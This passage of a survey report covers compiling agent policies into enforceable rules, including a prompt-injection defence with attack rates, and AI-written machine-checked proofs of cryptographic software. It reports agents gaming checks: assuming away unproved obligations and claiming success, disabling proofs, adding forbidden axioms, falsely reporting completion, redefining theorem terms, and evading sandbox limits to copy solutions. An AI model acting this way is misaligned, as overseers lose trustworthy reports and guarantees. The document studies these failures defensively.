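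The high block rate could mean broader coverage, as Mondl and colleagues interpret it, but it could equally mean that the rules are too strict. A single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked all 86, and the study didn't measure how many legitimate tasks an agent could still finish. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing a record. These requirements are sensible, but the replay cannot show whether an agent that knew about them would have complied and finished its work. Cedar also keeps no memory between requests, so a rule such as "only after confirmation" works only if other software supplies the history.

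Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, asked what actually goes wrong when software enforces a model's rules exactly as written. Their compiler works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model (Gemma 4 26B, small enough for a company to run itself) proposes rules for each clause. It may only fill in the form "block these tools when this condition holds", choosing the condition from a fixed list. The model does this five times.
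3. A program checks every proposed rule against the descriptions of the tools, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

When the model could phrase conditions freely, it sometimes inverted a rule and blocked the permitted case. With the fixed list, a program determines whether a rule is a prohibition or a precondition, which eliminated this kind of error. However, people have to write the conditions (34 of them for three customer-service domains), the code that evaluates each one, and two small tables, one listing which tools can make a condition true and the other listing which arguments the condition reads.

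On the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the third step found these defects:

| Defect in the proposed rule | Airline | Retail | Effect if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Deadlock |
| Demands the customer's approval for mere lookups | 5 | 0 | Needless questions |
| Reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 | Permanent block |
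| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 | Permanent block |
| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Blocks unrelated work |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 | |

The deadlock came from a retail clause that required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could get past it. The compiler removes those two tools from the rule's list and keeps the rest. After removing duplicates and unstable proposals, it kept ten airline rules and five retail rules. A much larger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be used, although that domain has no authentication tool.

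These checks take little compute because they only compare names and lists. However, they examine one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock between two rules that each look fine separately, and Yu and colleagues show such a pair. They also can't verify that a condition on the list means the same thing as the policy sentence.

Rules that the compiler failed to produce let through more violations than malformed ones did. Yu and colleagues scored the results against a separate set of rules they wrote by hand. With the compiled rules, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent and from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One limits which card a refund may go to, and the other bans exchanging an item for itself. Most of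 the other violations involved a confirmation rule that should also have covered changes of address. Yu and colleagues cite a similar pattern in AgentSpec, another system for agent rules. For robots and other embodied agents, about 96% of the rules a model wrote for AgentSpec were right, but they caught only about 71% of what they should have.

The third system, *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), defends against prompt injection and uses a solver to look for gaps in its rules. The rules refer only to a record of the proposed action, never to raw text. This record has a fixed set of fields, each with a few possible values, such as whether the action sends something out, whether the task permits this tool, and where an argument came from. Software computes some fields directly. For others, such as whether a recipient's address came from untrusted text, a language model reads the context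 and picks one of the permitted values. The rules come in three layers: permissions list the tools a task needs, invariants hold in every task, and obligations add a requirement, such as the user's approval, in doubtful cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted the rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and successful attacks, and revised them over ten rounds. In each round, Z3 searched for a record r and a verdict v that fit the rules but violate a security assertion written in advance:

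    exists r, v :  Domain(r) and Policy(r, v) and not Assertion(r, v)

Suppose an assertion says that the agent never sends anything to an address taken from untrusted text, but a draft rule blocks such messages only when they are marked high-risk. Z3 then returns a record with an outgoing message, an untrusted address, no high-risk mark and the verdict "allow". The drafting model removes the high-risk condition, and Z3 searches again. Once Z3 finds no such record, the assertion holds for every record. Administrators review the rules before they go into use.

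With the agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro, attacks on AgentDyn, a benchmark with open-ended tasks, succeeded in 8.6% of cases without a defence and 0.7% with ActGov. ActGov also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 77% to 60%. When the researchers instead used rules developed on a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. Such rules pass Z3's checks because an assertion of the form "never allow X" also holds if the rules allow nothing. When three different models drafted the rules without human review, attack success stayed at or below 0.7% for all three, while task completion ranged from 28% to 53%. The solver therefore guards only against specifications that are too permissive, and only where someone has written an assertion. It also does not check whether the record is correct, so if the model reading the context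 marks an attacker's address as the user's own, the message is sent even though the proof holds.

### Vague, inexpressible and mistranslated requirements

When a formal rule gives the wrong verdict, the right fix depends on the cause. If the written requirement has one reasonable meaning and the formula has another, someone should fix the formula. If the requirement has several reasonable meanings, no formula is correct until the author chooses one. If the meaning is clear but the formal language lacks the vocabulary to express it, the options are to extend the vocabulary or leave the rule to another safeguard.

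The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to list the details of an action and get the customer's "yes" before changing a booking. It doesn't specify whether one yes can cover several announced changes. Yu and colleagues require a separate yes for each change, and on that reading 66.3% of the unprotected agent's changes broke the policy. If one yes covers everything the agent announced, the figure for the same transcripts is 36.8%, so nearly half of the apparent violations depend on the choice of reading.

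They found the problem while auditing their own scoring rules. They asked a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge 159 of the agents' changes against the same clauses, and it disagreed with the rules on 77. In 30 cases the model had the facts wrong, for example by treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. In three, the scoring rules had missed a violation. But 43 were about interpretation: whether one yes covers several changes, and whether the agent had listed the details properly before asking. One remained unresolved. Retranslating the policy would not have settled most of these disagreements.

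Given two candidate formulas for a requirement, a solver can search for a short trace that one permits and the other forbids. A tool can then present that trace to the person who wrote the requirement as an ordinary question ("The customer agreed once to two changes. May the agent make both?"), which is much easier to answer than a question about the formulas.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested whether models can identify goals that cannot be translated into PDDL, a planning language. Employees of a video game testing company wrote 90 goals in everyday language, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. Forty-five of the goals were impossible to translate because they were too ambiguous, needed facts or objects that the domain lacked, or went beyond what PDDL can express. Six models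 from 2025 responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the 90 goals. Their most common error was producing a formula for an impossible goal, which each model did in two to four of the 45 cases.

An earlier version of the prompt led to many more such errors. Telling the models that a goal might be inexpressible, and why, helped reduce them. This simple precaution would also help with policy documents, since a compiler that must return a formula for every sentence will return one even for a vague instruction such as "be considerate". Balyo and colleagues counted any refusal of an impossible goal as correct and didn't check the reasons, so their results don't show whether a model can tell an ambiguous goal from a clear one that needs a missing fact. The distinction matters because only the ambiguous goal requires asking its author what they meant.

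### Testing a specification without a formal original

Planetarium can score a translation because it has the correct formal version. A company translating its own policy document has no such version to compare against, so it has to look for errors indirectly.

Checking can start with the rules alone. A consistency check tests whether anything can satisfy all the rules together, and a vacuity check tests whether each rule ever makes a difference. These checks find contradictory rules and, given a description of the tools, conditions that nothing can trigger. They don't test whether the rules match what was intended. The faulty meeting constraints pass both checks, since some values satisfy all of them and each constraint excludes something.

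Examples with known verdicts test a translation's meaning more directly, provided that they include cases the rules should reject. Zhang, Cai and colleagues change the meeting request so that David is free on Monday and Wednesday, Emma on Tuesday and Thursday, and Alex on Monday and Thursday, which leaves no day when all three can meet. If the translation doesn't exclude the other days, the solver still returns one, so this test always exposes the error. The original request may not expose it, because the solver could return the correct day, Tuesday, by chance.

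Testing guard code against examples requires someone to decide the correct verdict for each example. ToolGuard, which Yu and colleagues compare with their own system, has a language model generate examples of compliance and violation, then regenerates its guard code until the code passes. This catches coding errors, but if the model misread the policy, it can misread it the same way in the examples, and the incorrect code will pass.

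Recorded runs are another source of examples. NOMOS replays its rules over conversations in which an unprotected agent succeeded, and counts how many of the agent's calls each rule would have refused. In a telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" had become a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule was well formed, but it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition, applied to the tool that reactivates a phone line, refused none of 44 calls, so the designers could keep that part. Replay finds rules that are much too strict, but it cannot find missing rules because it only counts the calls that existing rules would refuse.

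Mutation means making a small change on purpose to see its effect. If someone deletes a condition from a rule and every test still passes, the tests don't check that condition. Another option is to change the English, translate it again and see whether the results change as they should, as in the meeting example with its new free days. Zhang, Cai and colleagues compare the solver's answer with one a model reaches by reasoning in plain language, and have several models debate any conflict. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because models can share a misunderstanding.

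Translating formulas back into prose lets people who can't read formulas check them, and this works better the more literal the prose is. A fluent model would probably render the first meeting constraint as "David is free on Monday or Tuesday", which matches the request word for word and hides the error. A literal version would read "David is free on Monday, on Tuesday or on both, and may also be free on other days". Fixed templates produce clumsier sentences than a language model does, but they cannot hide a formula's errors by correcting them in the translation.

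Asking a model whether a formula matches the text is the easiest way to check a translation, but the least dependable. In a test by Rosa and colleagues, their critic agreed with human judgment on only 13 of 24 translations, rejecting eight faithful ones and accepting three unfaithful ones. The critic in their main experiments was GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger model would presumably do better. Bad criticism can also make translations worse. In one set of 60 planning tasks, the number of GPT-4.1-mini's translations that matched the reference fell from 40 to 34 over the rounds of repair.

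People are better judges of what a policy is for, but they overlook things in long documents. The hand-written retail rules that Yu and colleagues used for scoring originally lacked the two clauses about refund cards and identical exchanges. The compiled rules lacked them too, so the omission went unnoticed, and the measured violation rate under NOMOS was 3.3%. It rose to 6.9% after the audit exposed the gap and the researchers added the clauses. Comparing two independently written sets of rules reveals an omission only if one of them includes the rule. Because NOMOS stores the source sentence with every rule, a reviewer can check more systematically by listing the policy sentences that have no rule. That list is often short enough to read in full, and someone can then decide whether each sentence needs a rule, needs clearer wording, or has to rely on the model's own behaviour.

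## Proofs written by language models and checked by machine

A team that has a specification still has to prove that the program meets it. For seL4, this took twenty person-years. Language models now write such proofs in hours or days, and nobody has to trust the model, because a proof assistant checks every step.

The language model receives a statement and proposes a proof. The proof assistant's kernel, the small part that accepts or rejects every proof, checks it. If a step fails, the model gets an error message showing where and what remained to be proved there, and it tries again. A bad proposal can't turn a false statement into a theorem unless the kernel has a bug.

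### A short proof and a short program

This Lean proof establishes that the sum of two even numbers is even:

    theorem even_sum (m n : Nat)
        (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
        ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
      obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
      obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
      exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩

The first three lines state that if m and n are each twice some number, then so is m + n. The next two lines name the halves of m and n a and b. The last line gives a + b as half of the sum and uses omega, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, to prove the remaining equation, m + n = 2 * (a + b). Omega must produce its own detailed proof, which the kernel checks like any other.

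If the model had given a * b instead, omega would have failed, and Lean would have returned an error for the last line. For example, when m and n are both 2, a and b are both 1, and twice their product is 2 rather than 4. The first two steps would still be correct, so the model would only have to replace a * b.

A program with a loop needs an extra ingredient. Imagine that a shop pays refunds in vouchers of a fixed value and hands over the rest in cash. In Dafny, the calculation could look like this:

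    method Split(amount: nat, value: nat)
        returns (count: nat, rest: nat)
      requires value > 0
      ensures amount == count * value + rest
      ensures rest < value
    {
      count := 0;
      rest := amount;
      while rest >= value
        invariant amount == count * value + rest
      {
        rest := rest - value;
        count := count + 1;
      }
    }

The "requires" line is the precondition, which the caller must guarantee. The "ensures" lines are the postconditions, which must hold when the program finishes. The loop invariant is a fact that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here it holds at the start because count is 0 and rest is the full amount. Each pass takes one voucher's worth from rest and adds one voucher to count, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, rest is smaller than value, and together with the invariant this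 gives both postconditions. Dafny also proves that the loop stops. This proof needs the precondition, because rest would never shrink if vouchers were worth 0. The proof covers every refund amount. For example, a refund of 47 in vouchers of 10 gives four vouchers and 7 in cash.

Dafny sends these checks to an SMT solver, so a person or model mainly has to supply the invariant. A model might start with "rest <= amount", which is true throughout but doesn't mention count, so Dafny would report that it cannot prove the first postcondition. The model would then have to look for a stronger invariant.

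Models can find invariants for harder programs too. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 verified a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit number and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit. The model needed about two minutes and three official checks. Its invariant was that both running values stay non-negative and that continuing from the current state gives the expected answer. The benchmark's own proof, which the model had never seen, uses essentially the same invariant.

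### What agents gain from this

An agent that writes code can also supply a proof that the code meets its specification. The recipient then has to read the specification and run the checker, which is usually far less work than reviewing the whole program.

People can also use the loop to verify the software that runs and restrains an agent. *PerMIT* (2026) does this for the memory that an agent keeps between sessions, where planted text could otherwise do lasting damage. Its Lean proofs cover an executable model of the memory system for a single user. Some situations, such as a run that aborts partway, have only paper arguments, and the version in which many users pool their trust has no Lean proof. Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed mistakes in the specification.

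The layers underneath are also becoming easier to verify. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported the verified C compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, reports verifying part of the compiler for the blockchain language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

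On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had verified software implementing the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team built a small command-line program, or harness, around libsignal, Signal's reference implementation. The harness sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs concern its compiled machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor design, rather than the source code. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because any error it introduced into the parts covered would have made the proof fail.

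The main proofs cover four security properties. Outsiders cannot read messages (confidentiality) or forge them (authenticity). Someone who steals a device's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages (forward secrecy), and once the thief loses access, fresh keys protect later messages again (post-compromise security). These proofs assume an attacker with ordinary computers and rely on stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography. A separate proof shows that the initial handshake stays secret even from a future attacker with a quantum computer. That proof is symbolic, meaning it treats cryptographic operations as unbreakable and checks only how the protocol combines them.

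Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the workflow, which took four weeks. People set the scope and wrote instructions for agents in different roles, such as specification writer and proof worker. The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, first defined in Lean what each processor instruction does and how memory and system calls behave. Researchers and several models then translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, all of which human experts reviewed, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The agents wrote the proofs, audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review.

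Reports give different line counts because they count different things. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which some reports give as "over six million". About 1.2 million of those lines are about the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the machine code. The 26,000-line figure covers the security specifications and the description of the processor, which the proofs assume and people have to trust. Lean checks about 250 times as many lines as that.

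To test whether the specifications could distinguish correct code from faulty code, the team reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into test versions. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version violated a security theorem, which is much better evidence than a failed attempt to verify the faulty code. But the team already knew about both bugs, so the test doesn't show how many unknown kinds of error the specifications would miss. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities.

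The proofs leave out key generation, the rest of libsignal and the Signal app. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that contracts and assumptions replace the low-level cryptographic components, which means the proofs assume those components are correct. Every theorem about the harness would still be true if somebody added code to the app that copied messages after decryption. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Signal's earlier verification work sped up the analysis and that DeepMind has not disclosed the project's cost.

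The team's main lesson was that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of its effort went into specifications. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, warned against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, comparing it to taking an exam you wrote yourself. A company has the same problem if it lets one model write both its agent's rules and the proof that its software follows them.

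### Microsoft's SymCrypt

In the DeepMind project, people had to work out what "secure" should mean for a whole protocol. Microsoft had a more definite starting point for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, because public standards prescribe step by step what each of its algorithms must compute. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust code for the library.

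The team translated the standards' pseudocode into Lean almost line by line so that a reviewer can compare the two. It ran these specifications on official test values and proved general facts about them, such as that decryption reverses encryption. The core specifications are about 2,800 lines long.

A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. It turns a function that changes an array in place into one that takes the old array and returns a new one, which is much easier to reason about. It also makes failure explicit, so an addition returns either a number or, if the result is too big, an error. Each main theorem states that for all permitted inputs the code doesn't crash and returns what the standard prescribes. Agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof. Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust.

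Early in the project, they needed about six months to verify one layer of the encryption standard ML-KEM. An agent now takes about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalize, write and verify an entire additional algorithm. They don't try to measure the productivity gain, because their tools changed along the way.

A bug in code for another algorithm, FrodoKEM, shows what such proofs can catch. One function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. It first combines all the differences into a single number d, which is 0 only when the lists match. Then it computes

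    (d − 1) >> 8

and keeps the last eight bits. The shift by 8 drops the lowest eight bits, and it should have been a shift by 16. For any d from 1 to 256 the result is 0, as it should be, so tests with small differences pass. But if d is 65,281, then d − 1 is 65,280, the shift gives 255, and the function reports that two different lists are equal. The error could also make the algorithm return a value that depends on a secret. The theorem covers every pair of lists, so no proof of it exists for the faulty code. Once the team had corrected the shift, Lean's automatic procedures proved the theorem by themselves.

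Proof attempts also led agents to an error in SymCrypt's code for the hash standard SHA-3. The code wrote some output bytes to the wrong place when a program fetched the output in several pieces. The agent could not complete the proof for that case, and it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. The SymCrypt team had independently found the same bug by testing.

Unlike DeepMind's proofs, these concern source code, so they rely on the Rust compiler as well as on Aeneas. They don't cover side channels, such as the time a computation takes, which can leak secrets. Some of the verified code is experimental, but Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that insider builds of Windows already use the verified code for SHA-3 and ML-KEM.

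### CryptoProver

Large programs have hundreds of internal functions, and each needs its own specification before anyone can prove properties of the whole program. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) let an agent write these specifications too. Their system, CryptoProver, receives fixed contracts for a library's public functions and a set of trusted mathematical facts. The agent writes all the specifications and proofs in between, and Verus, a Rust verifier that uses an SMT solver, checks the result.

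An agent can safely write internal specifications because the public contracts don't change. The proof of the public contract fails if an internal postcondition is too weak, and the proof of the internal function fails if the postcondition is false. During the main run, a machine-checked counterexample exposed a false internal specification, and the agent corrected it.

That run used Claude Fable 5 to verify curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The developers who first verified the library reported that it took three people five months of focused work. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, since people had already supplied the contracts, the trusted facts and the order of the tasks before the run began. They also wrote a specification by hand for chacha20, an encryption routine whose widely used Rust implementation nobody had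 verified. Claude Opus 4.8 then proved the portable version of the code correct in 15 minutes for $4.14. The team acknowledges that both libraries were favourable choices, and it had tuned the system on curve25519-dalek.

CryptoProver's tools and checks made a big difference. Without them, Fable 5 worked on the same task for 7.4 hours at a cost of $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. Like a refund rule that exists only in a prompt, the ban on new axioms in an early version of CryptoProver was only an instruction, and the agent added eleven anyway. The final version rejects new axioms automatically.

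### Benchmark scores from 2025 to late 2026

In September 2025, success still depended heavily on the formal language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine models on vericoding, which means writing a program together with a machine-checked proof. Of the tasks in the VERINA collection, 87% were solved by at least one model in Dafny and 47% in Verus. For Lean, where proofs have to spell out more of the reasoning, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports a corresponding figure of 25%. DafnyBench is an easier test, in which models only have to restore missing hints in existing Dafny programs. The best score there had already risen from about 68% in the original study to 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

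A year later, most of these tests were nearly solved. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services in which Claude Fable 5 delegates parts of a proof to copies of itself. Each copy works separately and returns only its result, so the parent doesn't receive the failed attempts. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. The table compares the system's results, and those of Serbanuta and colleagues on VeriContest, with earlier scores.

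| Benchmark | Earlier scores | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 tasks | 4.9% in the first study (2025), 96.8% later that year, 100% by another system (2026) | 100% |
| NTP4VC, 600 proof tasks from industrial verification | 3.0% | 99.5% |
| AlgoVeri, 77 classical algorithms | 62.3% | 100% |
| CLEVER, 161 tasks | 54.0% | 79.0% of the 143 usable tasks |
| VeriContest, 1,007 programming problems | 13.95% (May 2026) | 100% |
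| AEGIS, sample of 2,000 statements | new | 52.7% |

Some of these jumps look bigger than they are, but most of the progress is real. Ganguly and colleagues also count a task as resolved if the system disproves the statement, as it did for nine of the NTP4VC tasks. On VeriContest, the 13.95% came from GPT-5.5 answering once in Verus, whereas Opus 5.5 worked in Lean and could submit each proof up to 40 times, though 71% of its proofs passed on the first submission. When Serbanuta and colleagues used the benchmark's own Verus procedure on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

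The proofs have also become cheap. The VeriContest run cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per proof. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol proved every theorem in a sample of ten for about 40 cents each, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

In AEGIS, Ganguly and colleagues had a model write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated them with Aeneas, and had a model state properties of the translated code. Proofs of these properties must deal with overflow, array bounds and machine-generated loops, which textbook versions of the same algorithms leave out. With 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of those giving an explicit contract for the function. Some of the unproved statements may be false.

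Nearly all of the late-2026 scores measure only proving. As *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, the 54.0% on CLEVER is for proofs about programs that somebody else had written and checked. In the original VeriContest tests, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 92% of the problems but a correct specification for only 48%. Even a correct specification may omit something that matters. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy VERINA's and AlgoVeri's specifications with programs too slow to use, because the specifications don't mention running time.

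### How much carries over to ordinary agent software

Cryptography suits this method unusually well. Experts have already specified what the algorithms must compute, the standards rarely change, and mistakes are serious enough to justify the work. Most of the functions compute an output from their input without using a database or a network. Programming contests also provide exact problem statements. In each of the large projects, people who understood both the subject and formal methods wrote or reviewed the specifications.

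The software around a shop's agent depends on a payment provider, a customer database and other companies' services. Nobody has precisely described how these behave, so a proof about the whole system would need an assumption about each of them. The tools also have gaps. Aeneas cannot handle programs that do several things at once (concurrency), and AEGIS excludes programs that keep state between calls, as a refund counter must. Cade Metz of The New York Times points out that ordinary software is much messier than mathematics, and that its designers cannot foresee everything that goes wrong once people use it.

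Frequent changes are becoming less of an obstacle to formal verification. Signal's engineers already maintain proofs about the core of its newer post-quantum code, and Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that these proofs run again whenever the code changes. At Microsoft, agents repair proofs after code changes. But if a returns policy changes every quarter, someone still has to decide what the new wording means and revise the specification each time.

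The best candidates for verification in a shop are therefore the small parts that decide what the agent may do, such as the refund limit and the code that evaluates rules. If SymCrypt's costs carried over at, say, three dollars a line, verifying a 500-line refund checker would cost about $1,500. It might well cost less, since such code lacks the elaborate optimizations of cryptography. The shop would probably spend more than that on staff time to work out the policy.

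One-off scripts that an agent writes during a task are harder to verify, because nobody will write a full specification for them. But some useful properties, such as never crashing or never writing outside a given folder, are the same for every script, so people can specify them once and reuse the specifications. The AEGIS results suggest that models prove such partial properties much more often than full contracts.

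## What must still be trusted after a proof is checked

Once a machine has checked the proof for a shop's refund checker, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the code or the proof. The shop still depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish.

| Trusted item | How it could let a wrong refund through | How to reduce the risk |
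|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A bug makes it accept an invalid proof | Run several independently written kernels |
| Axioms | Somebody adds a false assumption, and the proof uses it | List the axioms behind each theorem and allow only standard ones |
| Specification | It limits each refund instead of the total | Review it, test it, and compare the program with independent ones |
| Model of the machine | It has unlimited whole numbers, but the processor's numbers overflow | Model the processor's real arithmetic and test the model against hardware |
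| Compiler | It turns correct source code into faulty machine code | Use a verified compiler, or verify the machine code |
| Unverified surroundings | The payment library reports the wrong amount | Verify more of them, keep the interface small, and check what they return |

Some of these measures replace one trusted item with another. DeepMind's proofs about Signal's machine code removed the compiler from the trusted base but added a description of the processor. SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to statistics to protect privacy, avoids the Lean compiler by using a custom extractor, which, as Lean's developers point out, then belongs to the trusted base. Similarly, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and having AI provers write the proofs. The kernel checks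 every proof, but only for the translated code, so a translation error could leave a correct theorem about the wrong program.

Attackers can also exploit the software that a verified program runs on. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes an attack on lean-zip, a verified Lean version of the compression library zlib. A 156-byte ZIP file listed its compressed size as the largest possible 64-bit number. Lean's runtime, the unverified code that runs compiled Lean programs, added a small overhead to this number, and the sum overflowed. The runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, then tried to read the full listed size into them. lean-zip's archive parser had passed the size on without checking it, and no theorem covered the parser.

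### Security software written by agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows how much can remain unproved when every check succeeds. Coding agents based on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that suits formal analysis. The software includes encryption routines, software for secure connections and a messaging client. GNATprove turned the requirements into proof obligations, small logical statements that must all hold, and passed them to SMT solvers. It proved all 49,280, including 5,039 for a hash map that a person wrote. The solvers got stuck on two kinds of obligation, which the agent then proved in Isabelle.

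The supervisor gave strategic hints and reviewed results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. Three modules (the encryption schemes ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, and a prototype for SSH connections) took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model costs. FrodoKEM took six hours of supervision, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. The ratio is 40 to 1, or about 20 to 1 including review and preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only.

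Most of the modules have only a proof that they are free of run-time errors, such as overflowing a number, reading outside an array or using a variable before it has a value. An encryption routine that returned only zeros could pass that check. GNATprove proved that the code computes the intended results for the hash functions, the AES cipher, X25519 key exchange, the hash map and the parsing parts of a certificate authority. It did not prove this for any post-quantum scheme or for the protocols that set up connections, and nobody proved any protocol secure.

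The SSH prototype contained a mistake that this kind of proof cannot find. After the handshake, both sides derive their encryption keys from a shared secret K, a hash H of the handshake, a letter X that distinguishes the various keys, and a session number:

    standard:  HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
    agent:     HASH(K, X, H, session_id)

The agent had swapped H and X. Both orders hash the same data without any overflow or invalid access, so every proof obligation held. The handshake also succeeded, because it depends on H and not on the derived keys. The error appeared in the first encrypted packet, when the program was tested against OpenSSH, the standard implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have passed, since both would have derived the same wrong keys.

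In FrodoKEM, the encoder spreads a message over 64 numbers, with two bits in each number in the smallest variant and three or four in the larger ones. The agent's code always used two. It passed all its run-time-error proofs and the official test values for the smallest variant, but failed those for the larger ones. Philipp classes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. More precisely, the FrodoKEM proofs had no specification of what the encoder should compute, because they covered only run-time errors.

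Conventional tests against something the agent had not written revealed both bugs. The proofs don't cover timing leaks either, so Philipp measured these with two tools and made the results a condition the agent had to meet.

### Weakening the question

An agent that cannot prove a statement may change what it has to prove. In the first version of ML-KEM, the agent silenced the obligations it could not discharge with a SPARK instruction called "pragma Assume" and reported success. In a refund tool, the trick would look like this:

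    Refund := Asked;
    pragma Assume (Refund <= Paid);

GNATprove assumes the second line is true and concludes that no refund exceeds the payment. If a customer who paid 40 asks for 100, the program pays 100, unless the shop has switched on run-time checks. Human review caught the trick, and Philipp banned it in the agent's instructions. The agent then switched off proof for many parts of the code. An automatic ban on that would be too strict, because SPARK cannot handle some code, such as the part that communicates over the network. People therefore still have to review every such exception.

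One subtler way for an agent to cheat in Lean is to redefine a term used in the theorem. For example, a theorem might state that 3 is the greatest number in a set, using IsGreatest from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. IsGreatest requires that 3 belongs to the set and that nothing in the set is larger. If the agent's file redefines it to require only membership, the theorem looks the same, but Lean accepts a proof of it for the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. This involves no axiom and no kernel error.

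*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) combines several defences against such tricks. The framework keeps its own copy of the theorem and rejects any submission that alters it or redefines a name in it. It also has Lean list every axiom the proof depends on, and its strict policy permits only Lean's three standard ones. On a set of 100 software proofs, Claude Opus 5 at high effort solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, and 96 met the strict policy. The audit found no axiom that an agent had added. The forbidden axioms came from unfinished or specially compiled proofs in the benchmark's own repositories, so an agent's proof can fail the strict policy even when the agent did nothing wrong.

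The agent works in an isolated workspace, where the operating system blocks other files and a proxy allows network connections only to the model provider. These restrictions are needed because agents in earlier runs got around a list of forbidden files, searched the disk for other copies of the benchmark and downloaded public reference material. Some of their proofs were nearly identical to the hidden solutions. In a later test of another proving agent, the proxy refused all 425 requests to code-hosting sites, which came from 26 of the 86 audited tasks. A copied proof is still valid, so copying mainly distorts the measurement of what the agent can do. But an agent with the same freedom could also edit the checker or the theorem, which would invalidate the guarantee.

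When a proof passes, a fresh model session recompiles it and looks for weakened statements and hidden assumptions, without seeing the first agent's transcript. The framework accepts the proof only if a digital fingerprint shows that the reviewed file is the submitted one. In earlier runs, the two files had differed in 5 of 97 cases. Lwin acknowledges that the reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent that wrote the proof, so the two may share blind spots. The review adds evidence about whether the statement is faithful, which the kernel cannot check, but it still relies on a model's judgment.

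### The libcrux dispute

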